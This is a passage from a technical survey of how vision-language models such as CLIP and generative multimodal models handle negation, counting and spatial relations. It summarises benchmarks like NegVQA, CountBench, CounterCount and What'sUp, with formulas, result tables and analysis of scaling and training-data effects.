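A model that answers in text can also ignore "not" in a question. To build *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) took questions from 20 existing datasets and had GPT-4o negate them, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each of the 7,379 questions has two options, the original right answer and an original wrong answer, which is now the correct choice. A check of 100 negated questions found 97 correct. Unlike NegBench, NegVQA doesn't usually require a model to notice that something is missing from an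 image, because the model can answer the original question and choose the other option.

All 20 models did worse on the negated questions, by 29.7 points on average. The best, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers scored 89% on a sample of 100, and most of their errors came from lacking specialist knowledge.

In some model families, accuracy first fell with size and then rose. Zhang and colleagues call this "a hint" of a U-shaped trend, and it was clearest on reasoning problems and documents. They explain it as the result of two abilities that improve at different sizes. If *p* is a model's accuracy on the original questions and *u* is the share of questions on which it takes the negation into account, their explanation amounts to

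$$
\text{accuracy on negated questions}=u\,p+(1-u)(1-p)
$$

A small model with *p* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.1 would score 42%. A larger one that answers better but still ignores most negations, with *p* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.1, would score 26%. With *p* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8, a model would score 74%. By this formula, Qwen2-VL-72B took the negation into account about 77% of the time.

Newer and much smaller models come close to that result. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports 70.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 73.2% for LLaVA-OneVision2-8B without special prompting. It also tests a rule telling models to answer the positive question and then choose the other option. The rule helped some models but lowered Qwen3-VL-2B from 51.0% to 29.8%, possibly because the model often stopped after the first step.

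Their own method reduces a question to a pattern, such as "Which X is not Y?", and shows the model three solved examples of that pattern. The model then writes one sentence of advice, which it reuses for similar questions. This raised InternVL3-8B from 65.1% to 79.1% and LLaVA-OneVision2-8B from 73.2% to 76.3%. Because similar questions share advice, Qwen3-VL-8B took only 36 seconds to write it for 1,000 questions.

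Much of the advice amounts to "choose the incorrect option", which suits a benchmark where the correct answer is always a wrong answer to the original question. Advice written for a different pattern still produced more than half of the average gain for the three 8-billion-parameter models. The method also raised scores by 2 to 17 points on 1,000 questions that imply negation without words such as "not". Neither result shows that the method would help when a user asks an open question without options.

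### Whether the cause is structure or data

Alhamoud and colleagues blame CLIP's weakness on a shortage of negated captions. In *SpaceVLM*, two of the same researchers argue that fine-tuning cannot fully solve it, because "not a cat" is true of dogs, apples and many other things, and no single vector can be close to all of them.

Their proof shows only that no vector can have a clearly positive similarity to every image without a cat. A vector that points away from cats could still separate the two groups by giving cat images a negative score and all other images a score near zero. SpaceVLM itself compares images with a single vector. *Is CLIP ideal?* makes a more general impossibility argument that also covers negation.

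Using a single vector can lead to the wrong choice when negated captions compete with affirmative ones. In the beach example, "no people" would point away from the people direction, so its similarity to the empty beach would be 0. The false caption "a beach with people" would score 0.71 and be chosen instead. Ranking images for one negated query is therefore easier than choosing among captions for one image, which is why NAES has to put its negated scores on the same scale as the others.

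A model could avoid the problem by giving the absence of people a separate direction. An image of an empty beach would then lie halfway between "beach" and "no people". The caption "no people" would score 0.71 and the false caption 0.5. But the image encoder would need a direction for every absence a caption might mention, and ordinary captions provide almost no training signal for them. This approach is far more practical with a short list, such as the 14 disease labels Kim and Lee used.

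CLIP's text encoder registers negation words. Sammani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's internal text representations, and it separated 4,000 captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. That accuracy alone doesn't show that CLIP understands negation, since a bag of words also records whether "no" is present. *Not Just What's There* (2026) similarly finds that a sentence and its negation are close together in CLIP's text space but appear separable.

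Shifting the text encoder's internal representations in the direction the classifier found gives a stronger result. On 900 short negated queries, it raised the share of top images that passed both of Qwen3-VL's checks from 44.9% to 54.3%, without changing CLIP's weights. The model fine-tuned on NegBench's negated captions reached 53.1%, and it did slightly better than the shifted model when smaller versions of Qwen3-VL judged the images. CLIP therefore learns some of what it needs to handle negation from ordinary training, but this has too little effect on the final score.

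Neither explanation holds in its strongest form. A frozen CLIP can handle many negated captions under a different scoring rule, so its embeddings don't make negation impossible. A shortage of examples isn't the whole cause either, because accuracy on negation-only answers stayed near chance after training on tens of millions of negated captions.

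## Testing counting and spatial relations

Changing one word in a caption is enough to test a model on number or position. For example, "three dogs" can become "five dogs", or "left of" can become "right of", while the rest of the caption still fits the image. Clean data is harder to find, because most numbers in web captions don't give a count of anything in the image. Some numbers and arrangements are also so much more common than others in everyday photographs that a model can often guess the answer.

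### Why a number in alt text is often not a count

For *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), Paiss and colleagues needed captions whose numbers matched what the images showed. Many of the numbers they found in web captions were ages, dates, addresses, measurements or product versions. Others repeated a number printed in the image or referred to things that weren't visible.

Printed numbers can mislead a model. In one search for "nine hearts", CLIP returned an image that contained the numeral 9 and eleven hearts.

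The team first kept only captions with a number spelled out from "two" to "ten", because numerals and larger numbers were mostly times, dates or addresses. An object detector then counted the objects of each kind in the image. If the count for the most numerous kind matched the number in the caption, the team kept the pair.

On LAION-400M, this filter found more than 158,000 pairs for "two" but only about 100 for "ten", or one in four million. The true figures are probably higher, because the filter also rejects a correct caption when the detector misses an object.

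A model trained on data this lopsided could lower its loss by preferring "two" to "ten" whatever the image showed. Paiss and colleagues therefore used about 37,000 image-caption pairs for each number from "two" to "six" in their own training set. They kept every pair they had for the higher numbers, from about 7,000 for "seven" down to 1,500 for "ten".

### CountBench and the counting loss

The team also used the filter to build a test called CountBench. It has 540 images from LAION-400M, 60 for each number from two to ten, and people checked every image-caption pair. The model compares each image with nine versions of its caption that differ only in the number, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

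Clean captions alone give a contrastive model little reason to count, so Paiss and colleagues added a second loss that sets each caption against a copy with a wrong number:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{count}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}}{e^{x_i\cdot y_i}+e^{x_i\cdot y_i'}}
$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the image's embedding, and *y*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ′ are the embeddings of "five dogs" and "eight dogs". A model that ignores the number gives both captions the same score, so its loss is 0.69 however well it recognises the dogs.

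The team fine-tuned CLIP and BASIC, a similar model, on the sum of this loss and the ordinary contrastive loss. Each batch of 32,768 pairs included 1,024 from the counting set. The table shows accuracy on CountBench and, for CLIP, the average gap between the chosen number and the right one.

| Training | CLIP accuracy (%) | CLIP average error | BASIC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7 | 1.53 | 18.0 |
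| Further training on general web pairs | 32.9 | 1.44 | 22.8 |
| Filtered counting pairs, no counting loss | 44.3 | 0.97 | 30.6 |
| Counting loss, unfiltered captions with numbers | 49.8 | 1.28 | 28.7 |
| Counting loss and filtered pairs | 75.9 | 0.49 | 69.0 |

Clean captions and the new loss worked much better together than either did alone. This fits the earlier evidence on binding, where the data and the objective both contributed to the failures. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 64.1%, compared with 65.0% after further training on general web pairs, so the model lost little of its ability to recognise objects.

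An image generator also drew the right number of objects more often with the new text encoder. On prompts for two to ten objects, it was correct 50% of the time, up from 20% with the original CLIP encoder. Since the generator receives only text embeddings from CLIP, this suggests that the original embeddings contained too little information about number.

CountBench probably overstates how well the improved model counts objects in ordinary photographs. The same filter produced the test and training sets, and in both, images with high counts are often simple flat collections, such as rows of icons. The model sometimes failed when objects formed a grid typical of a different number, so it may partly have learned to recognise layouts. The team did not publish its balanced training data, according to *SITUATE* (2026), so others can't easily repeat the training.

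The test captions come from LAION, so some models may have seen them during training. Kamath and colleagues therefore shortened them to phrases such as "3 light bulbs".

### Counting beyond a few objects

*CountVideoBench* (2026) describes a quantity bias in CLIP, whose predicted counts cluster on a few common values whatever the object. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) also concluded that CLIP handles quantity poorly, although the study used constructed images and captions that are simpler than real ones.

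*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that generative models tend to count accurately up to four or five objects and then get worse, and that they do worse still when objects overlap or hide one another. *GeoScope* (2026) adds that they underestimate large numbers and favour round ones such as 5 and 10. Asking a model to list or point to the objects before counting doesn't consistently help unless it has been trained to do so.

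Berger and colleagues found that caption writers also stop using numerals at around four objects, but this doesn't show that captions cause the limit in models' counting. Large groups are harder to count anyway, because a model has to count every object exactly once.

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested generative models on counting up to 20 objects of one, two or three types, and the models had particular trouble when there were several types. To count the cups on a crowded table, a model must also distinguish them from the plates.

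### Answers that come from expectation

Dogs have four legs, so a model that recognises a dog can give the right number without counting. To test whether models do this, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025, *Vision Language Models are Biased*) altered images of familiar things. They gave dogs a fifth leg, added a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo and removed pieces from chessboards. They asked five generative models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

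All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the expected wrong answer. The 17% average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51%, about chance. They averaged 11% on the six counting tasks and 2% on counting animal legs.

Some of these tasks are hard even without a misleading expectation. One asks how many lines are on a Go board, which normally has 19 each way. People given a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark.

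In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using mostly small numbers. They made 554 pairs of images, each with a normal version and an edited one, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four possible counts, with reasoning turned off in nearly all cases.

On average, the models answered correctly for 91.6% of the normal images and 49.5% of the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though these figures are based on the majority answer among 25 people for each image. On the edited images, 39.1% of the models' answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave some other wrong number. The best model on the edited images, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, scored 64.6%.

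A simple calculation shows how much guessing from expectation could produce these scores. Suppose a model gives the usual count for a share *r* of the images without counting, and counts correctly with probability *c* for the rest:

$$
\text{accuracy}_{\text{normal}}=r+(1-r)\,c,\qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{edited}}=(1-r)\,c
$$

The difference between the two accuracies is *r*, or 42%, which makes *c* about 85%. The usual count should therefore make up at least 42% of answers on the edited images, close to the 39% observed. These figures are averages over quite different models and subjects, but they suggest that most of the errors do not come from an inability to count to small numbers.

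Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones. The models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. An image of a three-legged dog requires a model to detect an absence as well as count, since nothing in the image marks where the fourth leg should be.

Recognising the subject in the image seems to trigger the expected answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that counts might be unrealistic also added 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

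Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the outputs of vision encoders, and the probes reached 95% accuracy at counting legs. The counting errors may therefore come from the language model, which may receive the evidence from the encoder and still give the expected answer.

### Whose left?

"The ball is in front of the car" can describe two different scenes, because the answer depends on the frame of reference, the viewpoint from which a speaker defines a direction. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) sets out the three main kinds:

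- An absolute frame uses fixed directions, such as north.
- An intrinsic frame uses the reference object's own front and sides, so the ball is near the headlights.
- A relative frame uses a viewer's position, so the ball is between the viewer and the car.

English speakers who don't specify a frame of reference usually describe positions from their own viewpoint, but not always. If a woman faces the camera with a cup in her left hand, the cup is on the right of the photograph, so a caption can correctly place it on either side.

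Some captions use "left" to mean the viewer's left and others use it to mean the subject's, which gives a model conflicting training examples when the two differ. If 70% of captions for such images used the viewer's left and 30% used the subject's, the majority would lead by only 40 percentage points. Adding more web captions with the same mix wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

A test has to state which frame of reference it uses, or avoid subjects with a front and back. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and Liao, 2026) found that generative models answer inconsistently when a question doesn't specify the frame, which could cause a robot to make serious errors. The paper's training set gives a separate answer for each viewpoint.

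### What'sUp: the same objects in four positions

A model can also answer some position questions by relying on how objects are typically arranged in photographs. Mugs are usually on tables, so a model can choose "a mug on a table" without checking where the mug is. On the spatial questions in VALSE, an earlier benchmark, the text-only language model GPT-1 scored 27 points above chance.

To remove this advantage, *What's "up" with vision-language models?* introduced What'sUp, a dataset of 820 photographs in 205 sets. Each set shows the same two objects in four positions. The researchers took the photographs themselves, using a tripod and moving only the objects. In about half of the sets, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In the rest, one object is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another on a black tabletop. People photograph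 dogs under tables more often than on them, so the researchers used treats to coax a dog onto a table.

For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition, which describes position from the viewer's perspective. Random guessing is right 25% of the time. Each object appears in every position, so a model can't do better than guessing by always choosing the object's usual position.

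Two stricter scores are more informative. The pair score requires the right answer for both photographs in an opposing pair, such as "on" and "under", and random guessing would pass 1 pair in 16. The set score requires all four right answers, and guessing would pass 1 set in 256. A model that always answered "on" would get 25% of single photographs right but fail every pair.

The table gives results (%) for six of the 18 models tested. XVLM's training data also marked where the described objects were in the image. XVLM-COCO was trained further on COCO captions, and BLIP-VQA on questions about images.

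| Model | Furniture: single photographs | Furniture: pairs | Furniture: sets of four | Tabletop: single photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| CLIP, larger | 26.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| NegCLIP | 32.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| XVLM | 50.7 | 31.1 | 1.9 | 33.1 |
| XVLM-COCO | 41.7 | 17.0 | 1.9 | 42.4 |
| BLIP-VQA | 57.8 | 44.2 | 1.9 | 37.7 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 25.0 |

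CLIP's pair scores are well below chance, as they would be if it favored certain prepositions regardless of the image. The researchers inspected the errors and found that some models did choose the same one or two prepositions for every image.

BLIP-VQA, by contrast, got exactly one of the two opposing pairs right in about 85% of the furniture sets, as calculated from its pair and set scores. It probably distinguished "on" from "under" but not left from right, although the published scores don't separate the two pairs.

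BLIP-VQA did best over all 820 photographs, at 47.8%. (The 56% in the paper's abstract is an average over What'sUp and two other tests, on which guessing would give 50%.) The researchers put human performance at 100%, which shows that the photographs are unambiguous, but they only asked people whether the right caption was the obvious choice, while the models had to pick it themselves.

#### Whether position has a consistent direction in the embeddings

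The researchers also tested whether CLIP represents a position the same way for different objects. They took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted the embedding of a mug under the table, and added that of a bowl under the table. If the change from "under" to "on" were the same for mugs and bowls, the result would be closest to the embedding of a bowl on the table.

The calculation worked in 9% of 7,200 cases, averaged over four versions of CLIP, compared with 25% for choosing at random among the four bowl photographs. It starts from a bowl under the table, so if the difference between the mug photographs is small or inconsistent, the result stays closest to that wrong answer. The same calculation with colours worked 61% of the time.

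### Why the attempted repairs failed

The study's search of LAION suggests why position is hard to learn. Excluding non-spatial uses, "to the left of" appears in only about 0.0005% of captions, or roughly 10,000 of two billion. In many captions that do contain a spatial word, the word can be guessed without the image because it describes the expected arrangement, such as a house "above water".

Some captions tend to score higher than others whatever the image. Subtracting each caption's average score on unrelated images, to correct for this, barely changed the results. Replacing "behind" with "in the background" helped more. "Background" appears in 0.84% of LAION captions, about four times as often as all the spatial prepositions in the study combined. Two OpenCLIP models averaged 52% when choosing between captions with "behind", where guessing would give 50%, and 67% when the captions used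 "in the background". The image embeddings therefore held some information about depth that the test with "behind" did not detect.

Fine-tuning the smaller CLIP model on four million LAION captions with prepositions raised its What'sUp score only from 31.0% to 33.1%. Adding hard negatives, captions with each preposition replaced by its opposite, lowered the score to 29.3%. The researchers concluded that the model could narrow the choice to the right caption and its opposite but couldn't distinguish between the two.

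The training loss doesn't fit that explanation well. It stayed at about 5.0, while a model that divided its probability equally between two captions would have a loss of 0.69. If the researchers calculated the loss in the usual way, 5.0 means the right caption typically got less than 1% of the probability, so the training may have failed for another reason.

A similar method did work for counting, and the quality of the captions may explain the difference. Paiss and colleagues checked each number against the image, and accuracy fell from 76% to 50% without that check. Nobody checked the prepositions in the four million LAION captions against the images, and the captions mixed frames of reference. When a caption uses "left" from the subject's point of view, the hard negative with "right" is correct from the viewer's, so training teaches the model the wrong answer.

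### Whether CLIP's scores reflect relations at all

What'sUp contains unusual scenes, which might themselves confuse a model. Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *ReCLIP*, avoided this problem by testing CLIP on computer-generated spheres, cubes and cylinders in eight colours. In one version, the model chose between a caption such as "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same caption with "right" in place of "left". In another, it matched a caption to one of two images. In a control task, the options differed in one of the objects instead of the relation.

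Six CLIP models scored between 43% and 53% when choosing captions and between 49% and 52% when choosing images, where guessing would give 50%. They scored between 90% and 97% on the control tasks. The models recognised the objects, but the relation between the objects had almost no effect on their scores.

Subramanian and colleagues then left the relation to a simple rule. For "the cat to the left of the dog", their method crops or blurs the image to isolate each candidate object, and CLIP estimates how likely each one is to be the cat or the dog. The method then combines the estimates:

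$$
p'(i)\propto p(i)\sum_j r(i,j)\,q(j)
$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the probability that box *i* contains the cat, *q*(*j*) is the probability that box *j* contains the dog, and *r*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the centre of *i* is to the left of the centre of *j* and 0 otherwise. Suppose CLIP gives one box a probability of 1 of containing the dog, and gives two others probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 of containing the cat. If only the first of those two is to the left of the dog's box, the rule selects it, even though CLIP gave the second a higher probability. The rule works because a box's coordinates give its position directly.

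### Position in longer descriptions

More recent tests use longer descriptions of real photographs. In *Exploring Spatial Language Grounding Through Referring Expressions*, Tumu and Kordjamshidi (2025) asked models to draw a box around the object described by a phrase such as "The brown table that is to the left of the black cell phone". They sorted 51 spatial relations into eight categories.

Grounding DINO, a model trained to locate objects from text, was right for 83% of phrases with relations such as "in" or "inside", 81% for "near" and similar words, and 69% for a category that includes "left", "right", "above" and "behind". LLaVA's scores were 49%, 47% and 36%. MGA-Net, which receives the coordinates of candidate boxes as input, did slightly better on the left-right category than on "near". This fits the success of ReCLIP's rule.

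All three models did poorly on relations of movement or direction, such as "through" and "falling off", but the test had only 29 phrases of this kind. The overall scores also measure more than spatial understanding. A detector given only the object's name from each phrase was right 56% of the time. If a photograph contains only one table, a model can find it without understanding the spatial relation.

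### What captions omit and what photographs never show

A model can lack examples of an arrangement because captions don't mention it or because photographs don't show it. Captions may be more likely to mention an arrangement when it is rare. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 photographs with a mug and a table show the mug on the table, and 1% of their captions say so. That gives nine examples of "on". If one photograph shows the mug under the table, and its caption has a 50% chance of mentioning this surprising position, the expected number of examples of "under" is 0.5. Rewriting the captions could add up to 891 examples of "on" but at most one of "under".

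Photographs show plenty of mugs on either side of plates, so a shortage of suitable images is unlikely to explain why CLIP can't tell "left of" from "right of". A better explanation is that captions often omit the relation or state it ambiguously, and that the training objective rarely requires the distinction.

Even if every photograph of a dog had a caption stating that the dog has four legs, a model would learn little about counting, because it could just associate "four legs" with dogs. To learn to count legs, it would need images of dogs with other numbers of visible legs, either photographs in which some legs are hidden or edited images like those in CounterCount.

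The What'sUp paper partly separates the two problems by fine-tuning CLIP on 300,000 examples from COCO and another collection of everyday photographs. The training data mixed ordinary captions with ones that stated positions correctly. On two tests made from the same collections, accuracy rose from about 47% to 64% on one and 60% on the other. On What'sUp's staged photographs, it fell from 31.0% to 26.7%. The staged photographs differ from the everyday ones in other ways too, but correct captions for everyday photographs were not enough to teach the model to recognise positions in the staged ones.

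## Checking whether scale or a language model removes the failures

Position words are rare in LAION, but a collection ten times as large would contain about ten times as many of them. More data might therefore make up for what captions leave out, and so might a larger model that learns more from each example. Attaching a language model might also help, because language models learn words such as "not" and "before" from ordinary text. Kamath and colleagues ran the same four tests on contrastive and generative models of different sizes, so we can compare these remedies.

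### Four tests of what captions leave out

In each test, the model sees one image and chooses the true caption. To test position, Kamath and colleagues used the 412 furniture photographs from What'sUp, with four captions each. To test number, they used 507 images from CountBench, each with nine short captions, for example "2 light bulbs" through "10 light bulbs". Generative models gave the number directly instead of choosing a caption, because they all did better that way.

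The test of absence has 800 photographs, each cropped around one object whose properties annotators had recorded. Each photograph has four captions of the form "a photo of a dog that is not black". Three deny a property that the object has, so only one is true.

In the 200 questions about time, the model has to classify an image as showing the moment before or after an event. In a made-up example, an uncut cake would fit "before the party" better than "after the party". These questions test whether a model can recognize the start and end of an event, but not whether it can follow a series of events.

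The table gives accuracy (%). Pairs of expert annotators scored 100% on every test.

| Model | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, base version | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| Base version with translated captions | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 51.5 |
| OpenCLIP, four other versions | 26.0–28.4 | 48.1–64.1 | 12.3–13.2 | 52.0–59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
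| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 60.0 | 52.9 | 40.6 | 70.0 |
| Molmo, two versions | 75.5–87.6 | 77.5–83.8 | 38.4–41.3 | 78.0–80.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 47.1 | 84.6 | 24.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.5 | 83.4 | 28.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98.5 | 84.6 | 46.4 | 81.5 |
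| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0 | 87.8 | 49.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

OpenCLIP did little better than guessing on position and time. Guessing on the position test would usually give between 21% and 29%, and only the base version scored outside that range. OpenCLIP did much better than chance on number, but the images in the number test came from LAION, which it was trained on.

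#### Why CLIP scores below chance on absence

CLIP's affirmation bias explains these scores. Suppose the image shows a wet black dog lying down, and the four captions describe the dog as not wet, not black, not lying down, and not white. Only the last is true. A model that ignores "not" gets the answer right only if "white" matches the image better than the three properties the dog has.

Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on negated properties was about 100% minus its accuracy at recognising the properties, and the same was true of negated objects. A score of 11.5% therefore means that in 88.5% of cases CLIP picked a property the object has, compared with 75% for guessing.

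A model that ignores "not" does worse on this test as it gets better at recognising properties, so a change of a few points is weak evidence about whether a model handles negation better.

### What happens as OpenCLIP grows

Kamath and colleagues then looked for trends across 32 OpenCLIP models. The models came in five sizes and had trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion LAION pairs. They had processed 3, 13 or 34 billion examples, including repeats. For each test, the researchers plotted error against training compute *C*, with both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to

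$$
\text{error}\approx a\,C^{-b}
$$

where a larger *b* means faster improvement and *b* = 0 means none.

As compute increased, error fell steeply on ImageNet but not at all on time. The position results were too scattered for a good fit, but they showed no improvement either. Error on absence fell very slightly and stayed near 87%. Number improved more clearly, though Kamath and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more compute. They found equivalent trends when they looked at model size and data size separately.

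A made-up example shows how slowly more compute can reduce errors. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cut the error rate by 30%, so that the first increase took it from 40% to 28%. Reaching 5% would take nearly six tenfold increases, or about 700,000 times the original compute.

The comparison with people is stricter than necessary because Kamath and colleagues put human error at zero, which a curve of this form never reaches. A target of 5% error would be fairer for number, but it wouldn't change the conclusion for position or time, where the trend was flat.

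#### Adding captions from other languages

People who write in other languages might mention things that English captions leave out. An earlier team translated non-English web captions into English and added them to CLIP's training data, which improved classification. Kamath and colleagues tested a model trained this way. It did worse than the base OpenCLIP model on position, number and time. It did slightly better on absence, but still scored below chance.

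The differences on position and time are small enough to be due to chance. The gain on absence may only mean that the model was worse at recognising properties. The drop on number, from 43.4% to 23.3%, is too large to dismiss.

Kamath and colleagues concluded that speakers of all languages omit these kinds of information. They inferred this from the model's scores, not from a count of what the translated captions mention. Berger and colleagues found that Chinese captions contain numerals more than twice as often as English ones, which conflicts with the conclusion about number. The result does show that adding translated captions didn't solve the problem here.

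Languages also differ in how they express negation. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a human-checked benchmark in seven languages. SpaceVLM, the scoring rule for negated captions, greatly improved results in English, Greek, Spanish and Tagalog, but its effect varied across the seven languages, so a fix that works in English needs separate testing in others.

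### What changed with generative models

By 2024, several generative models had nearly solved the position test. Qwen2-VL scored 98.3% and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5%. GPT-4o and o1 scored at least 95% on the time test. The absence test remained much harder. The best score was o1's 64.7%, and GPT-4o scored 22.2%, which is below chance.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the better results of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo to training data that mentions these things more often. That explanation fits the results for number and absence, where Molmo had more examples than LLaVA-1.5 and scored higher. It doesn't fit those for position or time, where Molmo also scored higher even though the audit found fewer examples in its training data than in LLaVA-1.5's. Molmo's data also included object coordinates, which the word counts missed and which may partly explain its better result on position.

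The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 may be better than the smaller one at answering multiple-choice questions, not at recognising positions. When Kamath and colleagues listed all the captions in one question, the position score rose from 37.6% with 7 billion parameters to 61.7% with 13 billion, while the other scores changed little. But Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, got 69.9% from the smaller model on the same photographs when they asked about each caption separately and compared the probabilities of the answer "yes".

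The format may also affect which relations look difficult. Kamath and colleagues found "left" and "right" harder than "on" and "under" for both kinds of model. But in the yes-or-no format, LLaVA-1.5 was more accurate at choosing between "left" and "right" (96.6%) than between "on" and "under" (76.2%).

### What a language model inherits from the image encoder

A language model can't describe a visual detail that is missing from the image encoding it receives. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for such details in pairs of images that CLIP barely distinguishes. Each pair had a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. The researchers inspected the pairs and wrote questions about the differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?"

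The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs of images, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Most of the generative models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and only GPT-4V and Gemini did better.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, number and position, and tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of each type. Larger models and more data helped with only two types, colour and the state an object is in. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's image encoder, tended to fail on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

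The correlations suggest that generative models inherit CLIP's weaknesses, but they don't prove it, because there are only nine types and some may be hard for any model. The researchers chose the image pairs because CLIP confuses them, so MMVP can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Adding DINOv2's features to LLaVA improved its answers, which is more direct evidence that CLIP's features were part of the problem.

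#### What the language model can recover

Li and colleagues challenged the idea that CLIP's encoder had lost the details. They compared a CLIP model with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder with the same weights. The table shows how often different versions chose correctly between "left" and "right" for both photographs in a What'sUp furniture pair.

| Version | Both photographs right (%) |
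|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9 |
| CLIP trained further on LLaVA-1.5's data | 1.9 |
| The same, with hard negatives | 1.0 |
| CLIP using the vectors for separate image patches | 9.7 |
| The same, with information about patch positions | 22.3 |
| The same, with a stronger text encoder as well | 10.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by a cheaper method | 68.9 |
| The same, using only one vector for the whole image | 8.7 |
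| LLaVA-1.5 converted to produce embeddings | 95.1 |
| The same, without the question | 0.0 |
| Chance | 25.0 |

CLIP's image encoder clearly captures left and right, because LLaVA-1.5 could hardly have scored 93.2% otherwise. The information reaches the language model through the vectors for separate patches. When the language model received a single vector instead, its score fell below chance.

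The question matters too. The converted model makes an embedding from the image and question together, whereas CLIP produces the same image embedding whatever the user wants to know. Like CLIP, the converted model then compares its embedding with caption embeddings by cosine similarity. It scored 95.1%, so a model doesn't have to generate text to distinguish left from right. It failed without the question, and Li and colleagues conclude that the question leads the model to give more weight to the relevant patches.

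These experiments don't rule out data as a cause. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP instead of training it from scratch, and couldn't use larger batches. LLaVA-1.5 also remained far from human accuracy on other details, getting both answers right for 36.0% of the MMVP pairs, compared with 14.0% for CLIP.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested whether the language model does any of the visual processing. They measured how well LLaVA's internal vectors for image patches identified the animal or human body part shown, such as a cat's ear. In some runs, they stopped those patches from exchanging information with the rest of the image, in CLIP's encoder, the language model or both.

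Blocking the exchange between image patches in the language model made little difference, so the language model normally relies mostly on features the encoder has already computed. Blocking the exchange in the encoder also left performance fairly close to normal, because the language model could combine the patches itself. Performance dropped sharply only when the researchers blocked both. A language model can therefore repair some weak visual features, though these experiments tested object parts, not number or position.

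#### What the language model brings with it

Language models also struggle with negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most text-only models it tested were almost always right on affirmative prompts, but all did much worse on negated ones. Negating a prompt changed the models' internal activity but often didn't change their final answer. Disabling components that acted as shortcuts raised accuracy. Similarly, CLIP's text encoder registers "not" but gives it too little effect on the score.

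Increasing the size of a language model doesn't always help with negation either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which larger language models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Only training on instructions reduced the problem. In the 2026 paper's own results, accuracy was also very different when a prefix expressed the same negation instead of the word "not".

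### Where frontier models stand in 2026

The 2024 scores are out of date. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compares six newer systems, each at its strongest suitable reasoning setting. The table gives scores out of 100. The human scores come from the benchmarks' own publications.

| System | Counting | Spatial reasoning, 2D | Spatial reasoning, 3D and several views |
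|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.7 | 96.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 80.3 | 89.1 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | 84.2 | 66.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 76.1 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 76.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.6 | 79.3 | 75.2 |
| People | 94.0 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

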